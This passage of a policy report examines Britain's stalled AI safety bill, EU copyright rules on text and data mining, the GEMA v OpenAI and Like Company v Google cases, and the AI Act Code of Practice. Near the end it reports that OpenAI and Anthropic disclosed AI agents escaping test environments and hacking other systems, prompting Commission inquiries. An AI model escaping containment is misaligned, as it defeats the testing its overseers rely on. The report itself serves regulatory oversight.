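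This is a serious worry, because the institute can test unreleased models only if companies provide them. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government had spent weeks working with the developers and the US government just to keep that access. But this also shows how fragile the voluntary arrangement is. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI safety law, including the lack of a legal power to obtain models, a power the short bill would have created. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Companies would then have to choose between accepting tests and giving up British customers. Britain is a much smaller market than the European Union, so it's hard to be sure which they would choose.

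### How much of the delay copyright explains

The evidence that copyright started the delay is weak. Reporters had a full explanation in February 2025 that didn't involve copyright, and the reason Reynolds gave in December 2026 was again about American companies. There is better evidence, from government sources at the time, that copyright prolonged the delay. Ministers had tied copyright to the AI bill by June 2025 and paused copyright reform in March 2026, so copyright can account for at most about nine months of a delay that has lasted nearly two years.

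Even those nine months are doubtful. The UK government had held back in February to stay close to Washington, and it had little reason to become bolder in June 2025, when the US Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. A wider bill may have been a more comfortable explanation for waiting. Cabinet papers or the recollections of Kyle's officials could settle this, but neither is public.

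The artists did not ask ministers to delay the AI safety bill. Kidron wanted disclosure rules immediately, in the data bill, but ministers insisted on moving copyright to a later law. If ministers had accepted her amendment in May 2025, rights holders would still have opposed the opt-out, but ministers would have had less need to promise them a place in the AI safety bill, which might have made it easier to keep that bill short.

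## The European Union: copyright duties inside the AI Act

British ministers never produced their combined bill, but the European Union has had a law covering both copyright and AI safety since 2024. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect copyright and imposes safety duties on developers of the most advanced models. EU legislators didn't have to decide whether developers may train on copyrighted work, because a rule the EU adopted in 2019 seemed to cover this.

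### An exception with an opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets people copy works for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. The copier must have lawful access to the work, and the owner must not have opted out. Online, an owner usually opts out through robots.txt, a file listing the pages that web crawlers should not visit. Research organisations have a separate exception that owners can't opt out of.

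A developer can therefore train for free on a newspaper's website until the newspaper objects. The British government preferred a similar rule until March 2026. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as a workable compromise that needs standard machine-readable signals. Biga also makes the fair point that no rule can maximise the benefits to both sides, because easier access to data leaves its owners with less.

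Legislators adopted the exception three years before ChatGPT appeared, and courts are still working out how much of generative AI it covers.

### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, the German music royalty society that beat Suno in July 2026, had already won a case against OpenAI in November 2025. The Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright in nine song lyrics, both because its model had memorised them and because ChatGPT reproduced them. The judges rejected OpenAI's claim to be a research organisation and held that the mining exception does not cover storing and outputting protected text, according to eWEEK's *German Court Ruling Could Change AI's Tune*. The same month, the High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's photographs.

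The Munich court granted an injunction, ordered OpenAI to disclose information and left damages for later, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*. The court accepted that a developer can't easily remove training data from a finished model, but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests filters, licences or retraining for later versions.

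A filter would stop ChatGPT from printing the lyrics but leave them in the weights. If higher courts agree that the weights contain a copy, only a licence or a different model would fully solve the problem. OpenAI could pay to license nine songs, but to license everything a frontier model has memorised, it would first have to find out what that is. The ruling was not final, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

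### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The European Audiovisual Observatory noted that the Munich judges referred to a Hungarian case in which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, was due to interpret the same rules. In that case Like Company, a publisher of ad-funded news websites, is suing Google. One of its sites reported in July 2023 that a singer wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When somebody asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article, it described a pool 25 metres long and the objections of critics. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that neither the pool nor the objections were in the article.

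A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice two questions about training and two about the chatbot's answers. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, the Court's adviser on the case, proposed replies in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026). He called the training questions hypothetical because nothing indicated that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, but he answered them anyway and said the exception generally permits training.

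Szpunar set two limits on the exception, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026). Developers may not use obviously illegal sources such as shadow libraries or break through technical barriers, and they must respect opt-outs. He is stricter on the first limit than Judge Alsup, who excused Anthropic's training despite its pirated library. Under Szpunar's reading, a developer that trained on pirated books in Europe could not rely on the exception at all.

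A chatbot's answers may infringe copyright if the chatbot got around a paywall, or if they reuse an article's wording so recognisably that a reader no longer needs the original, according to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). Repeating only the facts does not infringe. The example given by Like Company probably doesn't reuse enough of the article's wording to infringe, because Gemini made up so much of the summary.

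Kitson (2026) notes in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* that a ruling against Google could make it pay publishers. The law professor Schrepel (2026) objects in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that the court adviser's opinion assumes publishers can bargain with Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. A group of copyright scholars warns in the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash judgment could push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by foreign multinationals, without settling how creators consent or get paid.

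The Court often follows its advisers but doesn't have to, and the judges were still deliberating in late November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Szpunar wrote that intellectual property law "can only address a small fraction" of AI's consequences.

### Two sets of duties

Article 53 of the AI Act requires nearly every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. The company must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train the model. The Act's preamble says the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place, in an attempt to close the gap that let Stability AI escape Getty's training claim in London.

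Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Developers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show compliance another way. The code has 40 measures, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts five on copyright. Most of the others concern safety.

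| | Copyright chapter | Safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | All general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk |
| Before release | Have a written copyright policy | Complete a full risk assessment and decide whether the risks are acceptable |
| Main limits | Respect opt-outs and paywalls, don't crawl officially recognised pirate sites, limit infringing outputs | Add safeguards and reassess if the risks are unacceptable |
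| Regulator receives | No routine filing | The unredacted safety framework within five business days, and reports on each model |
| When something goes wrong | Handle complaints from rights holders | Report serious incidents, some within two days |

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) requires fairly little. It states that following it does not amount to complying with copyright law, so signatories can still be sued. Its rule on pirate sites covers only web crawling, so a company that torrented books, as Anthropic did, might break the law without breaking the code. According to Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*, an earlier draft would have made signatories investigate datasets that others had compiled, but the final text dropped this. It also dropped a measure against memorisation in the model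 itself and kept only safeguards on outputs (Communia, 2025). Four months later, the Munich ruling found infringement in the model as well as in its outputs.

The safety chapter is much more demanding. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a developer to define tiers of risk, explain what safeguards each tier needs, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The developer must review this framework at least once a year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said the chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time. The main weakness is that the developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

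### Who signed what

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. None of them is a Chinese developer.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. In July 2025 it said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions an over-reach, as Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, reported. Five months later xAI sued California over its training data law, AB 2013. Refusing the copyright chapter did not free the company from Article 53, and it still has to show by other means that it complies.

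Meta signed nothing. It said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

xAI's choice suggests that copyright could have cost the EU a safety commitment if the code had been a single document. The company would then have had to accept rules it disliked or reject the safety measures along with them. Because it could sign one chapter, the copyright dispute did no such damage. Meta had the same choice and still refused, so copyright can't fully explain its decision. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, meanwhile, signed the copyright chapter while authors or publishers were suing them, which they could do cheaply because the chapter demands so little.

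Copyright does not seem to have taken much of the safety experts' time either. None of the nine chairs and vice-chairs listed in the safety chapter is among the two people listed in the copyright chapter.

The EU also had an easier task than Britain, where ministers were still trying to choose a basic rule on mining. The EU had already set its rule in a 2019 exception, so the AI Act only had to make developers follow it.

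### What a training summary reveals

The Commission published a template for the training summary in July 2025. A developer has to name the large public datasets it used and list the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. It also has to say whether it used licensed material, user data or text written by other models, and describe how it handled opt-outs and removed illegal content.

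This is far more useful than what OpenAI published under California's law. A newspaper could look for its domain on the list to check whether the developer had crawled it despite an opt-out. Szpunar pointed rights holders to the summaries for roughly this purpose. A novelist would learn much less, because the template doesn't require developers to list individual works.

A safety researcher could download the public datasets a developer names and search them for material such as detailed laboratory methods for growing viruses. That would show what the developer started with, but probably not what it filtered out before training, because the template's question is about illegal content and most virology papers are legal. The names of models used to write synthetic text could be more useful, since a model trained on another model's answers may pick up some of its flaws.

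The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can get more than this. The safety chapter mentions checking training data for signs of poisoning (deliberate tampering) as one way for a developer to gather information about risks, and the AI Office would receive the results in confidence. The public summary was designed mainly to help copyright owners enforce their rights, and information about dangerous capabilities is reported separately.

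### The Commission's first moves

The duties began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, including by publishing summaries for those models.

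The Commission doesn't seem to have used these powers in a copyright matter so far. It is also a poor substitute for a court, because under the Act's preamble the AI Office should check whether a developer has a policy and a summary, not judge the training data work by work. A songwriter who thinks a model has memorised her lyrics still has to sue, as GEMA did.

The Commission has focused on safety. By mid-October 2026 it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters.

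Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. The two companies would have some trouble relying on that argument, because both signed the code's safety chapter, under which developers should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the code is voluntary and can't extend the Act, so if the lawyers are right, the Commission may have no power to penalise an escape before a model goes on sale.
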